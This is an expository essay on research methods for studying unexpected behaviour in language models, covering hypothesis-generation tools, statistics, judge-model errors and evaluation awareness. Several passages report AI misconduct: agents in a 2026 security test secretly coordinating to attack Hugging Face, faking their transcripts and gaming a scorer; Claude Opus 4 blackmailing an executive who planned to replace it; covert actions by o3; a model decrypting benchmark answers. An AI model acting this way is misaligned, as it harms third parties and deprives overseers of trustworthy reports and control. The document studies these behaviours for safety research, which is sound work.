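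A year later, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs from patients' reports. Their system first splits each set of texts in half and puts one half aside. It shows GPT-3 the goal and a few texts from the other half, repeating this with different texts until it has 60 hypotheses. Each is a phrase that can be true or false of a text, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia". A smaller model then judges whether each phrase is true of each text. The validity of a hypothesis *h* is

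*V(h) = average of T(h, x) over set A − average of T(h, x) over set B*

where *T(h, x)* is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that *h* is true of text *x*. The system discards hypotheses whose difference could easily be due to chance. People can then check the survivors on the half that the system has not seen.

To measure how often the system is right, the researchers constructed 300 problems with known answers. In a given problem, one set might be mostly about sport and the other mostly about art, with a more obvious difference as a distraction, such as one set being in English and the other in French. The table shows how often the system's answer matched the intended one.

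| Model that proposes | Goal and check | Check only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

Checking the proposals more than tripled GPT-4's success when it knew the goal, but the best version was still wrong about three times out of four. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages matter less than the benefit of checking, and they can't be compared with the 76% from the year before because the tasks and scoring were different.

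On 675 real problems, the system produced 3,296 discoveries. The researchers could not have people check them all, so they selected 21 that were relevant and likely to hold, and kept 13 after testing them on the unseen texts. Because of how the 21 were selected, little can be concluded about the other 3,275. One discovery was that reviews of an airline's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline. Human judges put the difference at 16 percentage points, and the judge model had put it at 38. The model's estimate was higher than the human one in all five examples that the main text describes in detail. The judge model may have scored too generously, but it had also scored the texts from which the hypotheses came, and a hypothesis usually fits those texts better than new ones. Across the discoveries, the two kinds of score had a rank correlation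 of 0.71, so the model's score is useful for deciding what to check first but cannot replace the check.

### Finding the difference before describing it

A language model that sees only a few texts at a time can miss a difference that becomes visible over thousands. In 2025 Movva and colleagues therefore used statistics to find the difference and a language model only to put it into words. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes their method in three steps:

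1. A sparse autoencoder turns each text into a list of features.
2. A statistical model selects the few features that best predict some outcome, such as how many readers a headline attracts.
3. A language model compares texts that activate a selected feature strongly with texts that do not activate it at all, and describes the difference. The description is the hypothesis.

According to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), hypotheses generated with a sparse autoencoder were better than those from methods without one, including just asking a language model.

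The second step can also control for other variables. If a new model writes longer replies than its predecessor, many features will differ only because the replies are longer. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* extends the method so that researchers can specify a variable such as length in advance and select features that help predict the outcome beyond what that variable predicts.

Even when a feature predicts the outcome, the language model may describe it wrongly. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains a common check, in which a language model receives only the description and a new text, and predicts on which tokens the feature is active. The correlation between predicted and actual activity shows how well the description fits. A good correlation means that the description is right, but researchers have to check separately whether the feature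 is related to the outcome.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the idea to compare models. They do not need access to the internals of the models being compared, because a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B with a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 features, processes the replies. For each feature, they computed the share of one model's replies that contained it and subtracted the share for the other model. When comparing one model with several others, they subtracted the highest share among the others, so a large difference means that the feature is distinctive of the first model. A language model summarised the largest differences in at most ten hypotheses, and a judge model checked each hypothesis on every reply.

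The first tests of the method used sets of texts whose differences were already known. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the known difference, giving 1 point for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 for anything else. The average was 0.75 for films of different genres and 0.8 for one model's answers in different tones. These scores measure similarity and include partial credit, so they are not the percentage of findings that were correct.

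In a comparison of ten models on 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in 20 percentage points more of its replies than the other models did, and invited further interaction in 46 points more. When one user described only a carton but asked how many eggs had left "the basket", Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket and answered several possible versions of the question. On average, the judge model confirmed larger differences for hypotheses from the autoencoder than for those from a language model alone. The language model's hypotheses also cost two to eight times as much to produce.

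Another comparison measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to programming problems showed structured thinking. The share was 19 percentage points higher with a system prompt telling the model that it was being evaluated than with no system prompt. Another system prompt might have had the same effect, so this result does not establish that the model behaves differently when it expects a test. A better test would compare two system prompts that differ only in whether they mention evaluation or ordinary use.

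The method can also track changes across generations of a developer's models. Jiang and colleagues found that successive OpenAI models gave increasingly nuanced replies that acknowledge trade-offs. To find regularities within a single set of texts, they look for pairs of features that often occur together even though their descriptions have little in common. In one test, they hid ten texts with an artificial pattern, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder found the patterns reliably, while a language model that read the whole collection found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

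The sparse autoencoder limits what such a comparison can find. Only 61,521 of the features had descriptions, possibly because the company that supplied them had removed many harmful features. The comparison could therefore miss the differences that matter most for safety. The reader model also accepted at most 2,048 tokens, too few for a long conversation or for the record of an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps).

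### More text than anyone can read

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents took part in a computer security test. They were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research study the records on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods.

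The investigators had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They read selected passages and some random ones themselves, but left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. To check how complete this set was, METR drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of them. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced six of the 15. OpenAI then searched for every agent in the test whose transcript mentioned the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the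 first set. METR repeated the check with another 100 messages and traced 99. It concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one miss in 100 the true share could be as low as about 95%.

The investigators sorted the entries in two ways. The first relied on the agents' habit of starting many messages with a word such as "ASK", "RESULT" or "HOLD". The investigators could use simple text patterns to identify what kind of message each of these was.

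| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Pieces of files (5,855 files in all) | 1,048,169 |
| Information or ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination | 3,854 |
| Automatic logs | 3,146 |
| Unsorted | 81,751 |

The unsorted entries outnumbered the sorted messages. Most seemed to be pieces of files, but some were real messages. METR left them unsorted because looser patterns would have put more entries in the wrong category.

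The second way was to sort messages by the project they belonged to. This was harder because a message often made sense only to a reader who knew what its author was doing. A model therefore picked out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read in the transcripts, and summarised their context. Starting from the investigators' rough notes, an analysis agent drew up a list of projects and refined it into 56 subcategories. Another model then assigned the messages to these subcategories. When the investigators grouped the subcategories under broader headings, they noticed that this model often confused attempts to alter transcripts with attempts to trick the program that scored the test. They merged the two groups because separate figures would have looked more precise than they were.

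The investigators looked for particular behaviours first in 10 to 30 random transcripts, and later in twelve searches of the whole set. In each search, GPT-5.6 Sol listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest. While following up a search for deception, the investigators discovered that some agents had faked the output of their own commands in the transcripts. The search had missed this, so they added a search for tampering and found at least 96 such transcripts, about 7% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because the new search also missed cases they already knew about. A search for anything interesting found some conflicts between agents, but many of its other claims were wrong.

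A low average error can be misleading, as with METR's estimates of when each action took place. The transcripts did not record these times, so the investigators worked them out from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the times around them. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The known times were also clustered, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without a known time.

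The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages in total, and the investigators had no time to read much of the analysis from several searches. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and when the investigators asked for a second review, it suggested that the first review had been too harsh.

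About 5% of the agents in the incident themselves ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. Repeating some of the searches with another developer's model might have exposed part of this bias, though two models can miss the same things. A stronger check would be to have people label a random set of passages before they see any model's summary.

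## How can a real pattern be told from chance or an artefact?

A search through a model's outputs can turn up patterns by chance. Suppose researchers compare a new model with its predecessor on 20 features of their replies, such as length or the number of apologies, and the models do not actually differ in any of them. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, so each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false positives across all 20 is 0.95^20, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one.

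*Means to valuable exploration II* (Höfler, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary study of 20 features of people's diet and 10 measures of mental health. About 10 of the 200 possible tests would be significant even if diet had nothing to do with mental health, so one significant result is poor evidence that any link exists. But if the sample is large and none of the 200 tests is significant, that is fairly good evidence against strong links, because they had 200 chances to show up.

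The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a 5% threshold becomes 0.25%, and the chance of any false finding drops to just under 5%. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's less strict method from 1995 limits the expected share of false findings among all findings to a chosen value *q*. Researchers sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *qk/m*, and keep the first *k* results.

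Both methods also miss real effects. The table covers a hypothetical set of 200 comparisons, 10 of which involve a real difference that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time.

| Method | Real differences found, on average | False findings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 9.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, *q* = 10% | about 4 | about 0.4 |
| Bonferroni | about 2 | 0.05 |

Researchers who can easily repeat all 17 or 18 uncorrected findings on new outputs may do best without a correction at first, since Bonferroni's method would miss eight of the ten real differences. Those who want to publish without repeating the tests have more reason to correct, because more than half of the uncorrected findings would be false. The choice also depends on the claim. Höfler and colleagues argue that researchers can test a particular link at the ordinary significance level if background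 knowledge already points to it, however many other links they look at.

### Choices that depend on the data

Researchers can correct for 20 tests only if they know there were 20, and often no list of the tests exists. Suppose a researcher wrongly suspects that a model apologises more to upset users. She graphs her English and French conversations, sees a larger difference in French, and tests only the French ones. She has run one test, but she would have tested the English conversations if their difference had been larger. Her chance of a false finding is therefore the same as if she had run both tests and reported the better one, which is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. With eight languages it would be 34%.

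Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish this from "fishing", in which someone runs many tests and reports the best. They think fishing is uncommon, and that researchers much more often run a single reasonable analysis but would have run another, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. The tests they never ran still matter, because a p-value depends on what would happen in other samples, so it is only correct if the researchers would have analysed those samples in the same way.

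Gelman and Loken give the example of a 2011 study in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence for extrasensory perception. In his first experiment, 100 students guessed where on a screen a picture would appear. They did better than chance with erotic pictures but not with others. Bem replied to critics that he had taken the hypothesis about erotic pictures from earlier research and had not explored the data. Gelman and Loken accept this but point out that many other results would also have fitted his theory. If the students had done worse than chance with erotic pictures, he could have concluded that arousal interfered with extrasensory perception. He could also have explained a difference between men and women, or between the first and second half of the session.

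In 2011, the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated the effect of such freedom by generating random data and letting an imaginary researcher make four choices (listed in the teaching notes *Questionable research practices*): which outcome to report, when to stop collecting data, whether to adjust for other variables, and which experimental conditions to leave out. According to *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a critical review of their paper, all four together produced a significant result about 60% of the time, although the data contained no real effect.

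An experimenter with a language model has at least as much freedom. After reading some outputs, she can change what counts as an apology, drop replies in which the model refused the task, or choose a temperature at which the effect looks clearer. Five such yes-or-no choices give 32 possible analyses.

### Held-out data and preregistration

Held-out data are observations that researchers don't look at while forming a hypothesis and then use to test it. The simplest way to get them from a language model is to divide the prompts at random before anyone reads the outputs, and to explore only one part. All replies to the same prompt should stay in the same part, because they share any peculiarity of the prompt's wording. Reworded versions of a prompt should stay together for the same reason.

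Researchers can then search as freely as they like, because they only need to correct for the hypotheses they test on the held-out data. If they search 10,000 features and test five of them on the held-out data, each of the five needs a p-value below 1%. Without held-out data, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0005%.

Held-out data are no longer new after the first test. Researchers who see a disappointing result, change their definition of an apology and test again on the same outputs are exploring those outputs too. How much harm this does varies. Developers of image classifiers spent years comparing their programs on the same test photographs from a collection called ImageNet. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by the same procedure, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But programs that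 had done better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder, and that repeated use of the old ones was not the main cause of the drop.

In preregistration, researchers publicly register a dated hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data. *The preregistration revolution* (Nosek et al., 2017) explains the purpose by distinguishing prediction, in which researchers collect data to test an idea about what will happen, from "postdiction", in which they use data to come up with an explanation for what happened. For an experiment on a language model, the plan would have to name the exact model version, the prompts or the rule for drawing them, the sampling settings, the number of outputs, the instructions for the judge model, and the result that would count against the hypothesis.

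A preregistered plan is weaker evidence with a language model than in a clinical trial, because an experimenter can draw 500 outputs in a few minutes, look at them and then register the "prediction". Nobody can run a 500-patient trial in secret before registering it. Registering a prediction after seeing the results is harder if someone else supplies the test prompts after the registration date.

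Critics also object that preregistration does not improve theories. *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”* reports their argument that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it, so better statistics do little if that link is weak. The paper replies that preregistration has another purpose, which is to stop people from using the same data both to discover a hypothesis and to "test" it. The two points are compatible. Preregistration can prevent this reuse of data, but if the judge model cannot recognise an apology, the result will still be useless.

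### The debate about exploratory analysis

In *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* (2012), Wagenmakers and colleagues complained that psychologists almost never commit to a method of analysis before they see the data. They wanted researchers to preregister their tests and label everything else exploratory. They wrote that the statistics become "wonky" when a researcher tests a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. They accepted such tests in exploratory work as long as nobody presents the result as confirmation.

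The statistician John Tukey, who made exploratory data analysis popular in the 1970s, explored data without using probability at all. In his method, the analyst draws graphs, does simple arithmetic, describes part of the structure, subtracts it and looks at what remains. Tukey was willing to notice some chance patterns because he did not treat them as conclusions. Looking back in *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1993), he says he always thought both exploratory and confirmatory analysis necessary, and that confirmation requires data collected after someone has clearly formulated the question. He also recommended an exploratory analysis alongside the main analysis of a clinical trial, to help plan the next experiment.

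Tukey's explorer runs no tests, while Wagenmakers and colleagues allow an explorer to run invalid ones. Feest and Devezer object that labelling a bad analysis "exploratory" does not make it good exploration. They see no reason why misusing a statistical procedure should reliably lead to good hypotheses. The label also seems to permit selective reporting, whereas someone who explores a territory properly records the dull and empty parts too. They prefer the statistician I. J. Good's standard that a pattern deserves attention only if there is a reasonable chance that somebody could at least partly explain it.

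They also object that the data from a failed test were selected by an earlier hypothesis, and if that hypothesis was poor, re-analysing the data may be of little relevance. Transcripts from a programming benchmark, for example, contain few upset users, so re-analysing them will not show how the model treats such users. Feest and Devezer support openness about what researchers did and did not plan, but deny that it is enough. That seems right, although the label "exploratory" still helps readers see that the p-values do not have their usual meaning.

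Others reject the division. Gelman (2025), in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing*, argues that graphs and p-values are both ways of checking a model against data. A graph can only surprise someone who expected it to look different, and that expectation is a model, even if it is unwritten. Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, think that committing to a prediction may bias researchers in its favour, and that a fixed plan can lead to a worse analysis when something unforeseen happens. For example, if the registered judge model turns out to count apologies that the model being studied merely quotes, following the plan would give the wrong answer. The researchers can report both the planned analysis and the corrected one, and repeat the corrected one on new outputs.

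In *Exploratory Analysis and the Expected Value of Experimentation*, the philosopher Colin Klein (2023) argues that exploration tells researchers which tests are worth running. This is his answer to a puzzle about how exploratory analysis can support anything. It is supposed to produce good hypotheses, but a good hypothesis is presumably one that might be true, and finding out what is true is the job of confirmation. Klein gives the example of a detective who has two murder suspects, Tony and Louie, and can afford only one wiretap. An informant who knows nothing about the murder says that Louie brags about his crimes and Tony never talks. It is now reasonable to tap Louie's phone, even if Tony is more likely to be the murderer, because a tap on Louie is more likely to yield useful evidence.

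On this account, exploration supplies an estimate of how large an effect would be if real, which determines how much data a test needs. For example, if exploration of a language model suggests that a system prompt raises the rate of odd replies from 5% to 45%, about 20 new outputs per condition give an 80% chance of confirming it. A rise from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 per condition. As Klein warns, the apparent size of an effect is not a reason to believe in it, because a search also picks out large flukes.

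Klein's answer seems too modest for some cases. He distinguishes exploratory data analysis from exploratory experimentation, which he agrees aims at the truth, but the two are hard to separate when the same person varies the prompts and reads the outputs. When two copies of Claude turned to the subject of consciousness in all 200 conversations, the result did more than justify a further test. It ruled out chance as a serious explanation, though the pattern could still have been an artefact.

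Machine learning has the same difficulty with its own methods. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, looked at 115 articles on methods in biostatistics and concluded that most such research is exploratory, even where it appears to be confirmatory. People who introduce a new method usually evaluate it in the same paper, on data and settings they chose while developing it, and Lange and colleagues count this as exploration. A confirmatory study would state a specific claim in advance, such as that method A is on average ten times faster than method B, and define the range of data sets to which the claim applies. Preferably, people with no stake in either method would run the study. The same applies to a new way of probing models, which tends to look best on the examples its inventors picked.

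### Cues from the experimenter

New data and good statistics protect against chance, but an artefact reappears whenever researchers repeat the experiment in the same way. They have to change the set-up to expose it.

In 1904 a horse named Hans became famous in Berlin because he seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out answers with a hoof, for strangers as well as for his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, and a commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one series with numbers on cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time when he hadn't. Pfungst worked out that questioners were unintentionally cueing Hans. They leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the count was right, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw this. More repetitions with informed questioners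 would only have made the false result look firmer.

A person chatting with a language model can give cues in the same way. She may ask "Are you sure?" after an unexpected answer and move on after an expected one. She may also stop the conversation at its most striking moment. Researchers can control for this by writing all follow-up messages beforehand, or by leaving them to someone who does not know which answer the researchers hope for. They can also lead the model in the opposite direction. If it agrees both when a question suggests that it has feelings and when a question suggests that it has none, its answers reflect the question.

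The cue may also be in the data. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a program that recognised horses in photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried a line of text naming their source, and the program had learned to rely on it. When the researchers pasted the text onto a picture of a car, the program classified the car as a horse. Testing on held-out photographs had not revealed the problem, because those photographs came from the same collection and included the same text.

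### The metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. On two- and three-digit arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores on many other tasks followed the same pattern.

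Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed most of these jumps to the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the answer has *L* tokens and only a perfect answer counts, the model's score is about *p^L*. For an answer of ten tokens, a steady improvement in *p* then looks like this:

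| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by how many tokens had to be changed to correct them, the sharp jump became a smooth improvement. They also gave the models more questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand times will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. On the longer test, the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred with just two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct multiple-choice option. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks by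 choosing a suitable metric.

Wei replied in 2023 that people often care about exact matches, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) raised a different objection. It compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. On several benchmarks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then rose, even when measured with continuous metrics.

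So the metric explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all of them. The disagreement is also partly about what needs explaining, because a user may well find that a model suddenly becomes useful for arithmetic even though nothing sudden happens in the model. To control for this kind of artefact, researchers can score the same outputs in several ways, including at least one that gives partial credit, and use enough questions to distinguish a low success rate from zero.

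### Striking examples

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced images from descriptions, and any writing in the images was usually gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis asked it for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and then used the gibberish from the picture as a new prompt. The string "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds, and another string seemed to mean insects. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the program had a hidden vocabulary.

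Benjamin Hilton, a researcher who tried the strings himself, responded on Twitter within days. The birds appeared fairly reliably, but the supposed word for insects often produced other things, and adding a phrase such as "3D render" could change the subject completely. He also noted that "Apoploe" resembles parts of the Latin names of bird families. Raphaël Millière (2022) explored this kind of explanation in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. He joined pieces of the words for "bird" in several European languages into "uccoisegeljaros", and image programs drew birds. Such programs break unfamiliar words into fragments, so a made-up word can work if its fragments occur in real ones. Daras and Dimakis had thus found a real effect, but a few strings were not enough evidence to call it a vocabulary. To test whether the program has a vocabulary, researchers could generate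 several hundred gibberish strings by a fixed rule, draw ten images for each and have people who do not know the strings name the subjects. They could then measure how often a string gives a consistent subject and whether it keeps that subject in a longer sentence.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares current research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The early reports contained memorable anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She could have been inventing a name for the swan or remarking separately on the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace began his own project with a chimpanzee called Nim hoping to show that an ape could form sentences. But when he and his colleagues reviewed videos of Nim in 1979, they found that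 he mostly signed after his teachers had, often repeating their signs, and that his longer strings of signs added little beyond repetition.

Summerfield and colleagues see some of the same weaknesses in research on scheming: anecdotes in place of rates, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what scheming is, and a habit of describing outputs in terms of desires and intentions. Their comparison is a warning about methods and does not show that models never scheme. AI researchers do have one advantage, because they can rerun a striking conversation from any point and count how often it goes the same way, whereas nobody could put Washoe back in front of the same swan in the same state a thousand times. They can also remove the sentence that gave the model a motive and count again. Reporting an anecdote about a model without measuring how often the behaviour occurs is therefore harder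 to excuse.

### Errors of the judge model

Many counts in this field come from judge models, and a judge that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false findings. Suppose that a judge recognises 90% of odd replies and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If 2% of replies are really odd, it will flag

*0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%*

of them, and almost three quarters of the flagged replies will be ordinary. If researchers know both error rates, they can recover the true rate *r* from the observed rate *o*:

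*r = (o − f) / (s − f)*

where *s* is the share of odd replies that the judge recognises and *f* the share of ordinary replies that it wrongly flags. They have to estimate these shares from replies that people have labelled. With 200 ordinary replies, the estimate of *f* has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which makes the corrected rate of 2% uncertain by about 1.8 points. Rare behaviours therefore need either a large set of human labels or a person who reads everything the judge has flagged.

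The judge's errors are more misleading when they differ between conditions. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of short replies but 10% of long ones, a system prompt that only makes replies longer can raise the flagged share from 6.7% to 11.6% without changing the true rate. Repeating the experiment on new outputs will reproduce this false effect. To detect it, researchers need human labels from each condition, made by people who don't know which condition a reply came from.

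Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, measured several biases of this kind. They asked judge models which of two answers was better, then asked again with the order swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and an early Claude model in only 24%. They also padded answers by repeating points in different words. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the padded version 9% of the time, and two weaker judges did so 91% of the time. Yet GPT-4 agreed with human experts on more than 80% of clear preferences, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. These judges are long out of date, but any judge can agree with people often and still have a strong bias, and both controls remain easy to run.

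### Systems that react to being tested

Running a generative model does not change it, so an experimenter can repeat the same question a thousand times without earlier runs affecting later ones. In this sense, Holtzman and colleagues' 2023 claim that researchers can study these models without observer effects is still true. But the test is part of the model's input, and signs of a test can affect the output just as any other input can.

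Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 data sets and asked models how likely each was to be a test. For a random pair of one test and one real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher rating 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the people in the study reached 92%.

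A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently in one. Evidence that models do behave differently comes from other experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, they told the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. Because the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into, the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

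In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. To check whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers altered the reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning mentioned testing more, and more common when it mentioned testing less. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model suspected it was being tested. This agrees with the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where researchers changed the model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

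By 2026 this had begun to limit what testers could conclude. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research saw no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but that the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further work. This affects capability scores too. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that, on two questions of a web-search benchmark, the same model had guessed it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. The OpenAI agents that tried to trick a scoring program in July 2026 were also responding to the test, not only to the task.

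Several designs still work, though each has a limitation. Researchers can compare the model's responses to two prompts that differ only in whether they include a sentence about evaluation. The difference shows how strongly the model responds to that sentence, but the prompt without it may still look like a test. Researchers can also take real conversations, with the users' permission, cut them off before the model's reply and let the new model continue. These contexts look real because they come from actual use. This works less well for agents, since somebody has to simulate the files and websites that the agent would change, and the simulation may reveal that it is a test.

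When the context has to be artificial, the experimenter can show it to the model in a separate conversation and ask how likely it is to be a test. Asking during the experiment might create the suspicion she wants to measure. She can then check whether the behaviour changes as the contexts become more convincing. If the model gives odd replies in 1% of obvious tests, 4% of doubtful ones and 9% of those it takes for real, the overall average is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Changing the model's internal activity, as was done with Sonnet 4.5, requires access to the model. It also requires a comparison with equally large changes in random directions, to rule out side effects.

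How much it matters that a model recognises a test also depends on the result. If the model does something harmful even after writing that it is in a test, researchers still know that it can do so, but if it behaves well after recognising the test, they have learned only how it behaves in tests.

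## What counts as evidence at each stage?

Researchers usually have to establish several simpler claims before they can explain why a new model behaves oddly. They note an anomaly, show that it is reproducible, map the conditions under which it occurs, find a rule that predicts new cases, and finally identify a mechanism. Each of these five stages needs evidence that the earlier ones do not supply.

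| Stage | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open | What sends the inquiry back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noted anomaly | this model gave this output in this context at least once | how often it does so, and why | the record is wrong, or older models do the same |
| Reproducible effect | the output recurs in this set-up, more often than in a control | whether it occurs in other set-ups | new outputs or training runs lack it, or the control shows it too |
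| Regularity with known boundaries | it occurs in contexts of one kind and not of another | what happens in untested contexts | an exception inside the boundaries |
| Rule that predicts new cases | forecasts for untested contexts come true | whether the rule names the cause | a forecast fails |
| Mechanism | changing certain parts of the system changes the behaviour as the explanation implies | whether other parts contribute, and whether other models work the same way | an arbitrary change does as much, or a rival explanation fits equally well |

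Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) divides research by what the researcher is trying to do. After choosing a problem, researchers explore to gain information. They then look for enough evidence to convince themselves of a hypothesis, and finally reduce their findings to a few claims that would convince a sceptic. The standard of evidence rises because a sceptic has not seen the small observations that persuaded the researcher, and will look for other explanations.

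Nanda's standards can apply to any of the five claims. A researcher may have enough evidence to convince a sceptic that an anomaly occurred, but only a hunch about its mechanism. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis while they are still exploring. He also considers it normal to go back to exploring, even while writing up results.

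Researchers have followed emergent misalignment through all five stages. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

### Noticing the anomaly

Owain Evans, the paper's last author, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that Betley's group found the effect by accident while studying whether language models can describe behaviors they acquired in fine-tuning. The group had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When they asked this model about its limitations, it answered that it sometimes wrote such code. They also asked it to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, and its rating was much lower than the original model's.

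In a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley says the group then wondered whether the model really was misaligned. He asked it some open questions, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and some of its answers named leading Nazis.

At this stage the evidence supported very little. Evans was sceptical, because fine-tuning on a very narrow task can damage a model so that it answers almost at random on other subjects, and some random answers will look malicious. Still, a single well-documented answer can prove that a behaviour is possible. It can prove that the model wrote a list of Nazis, but not that the model admires them. The record has to include the exact model, the whole context and the sampling settings, so that others can check that nothing in the prompt asked for the answer.

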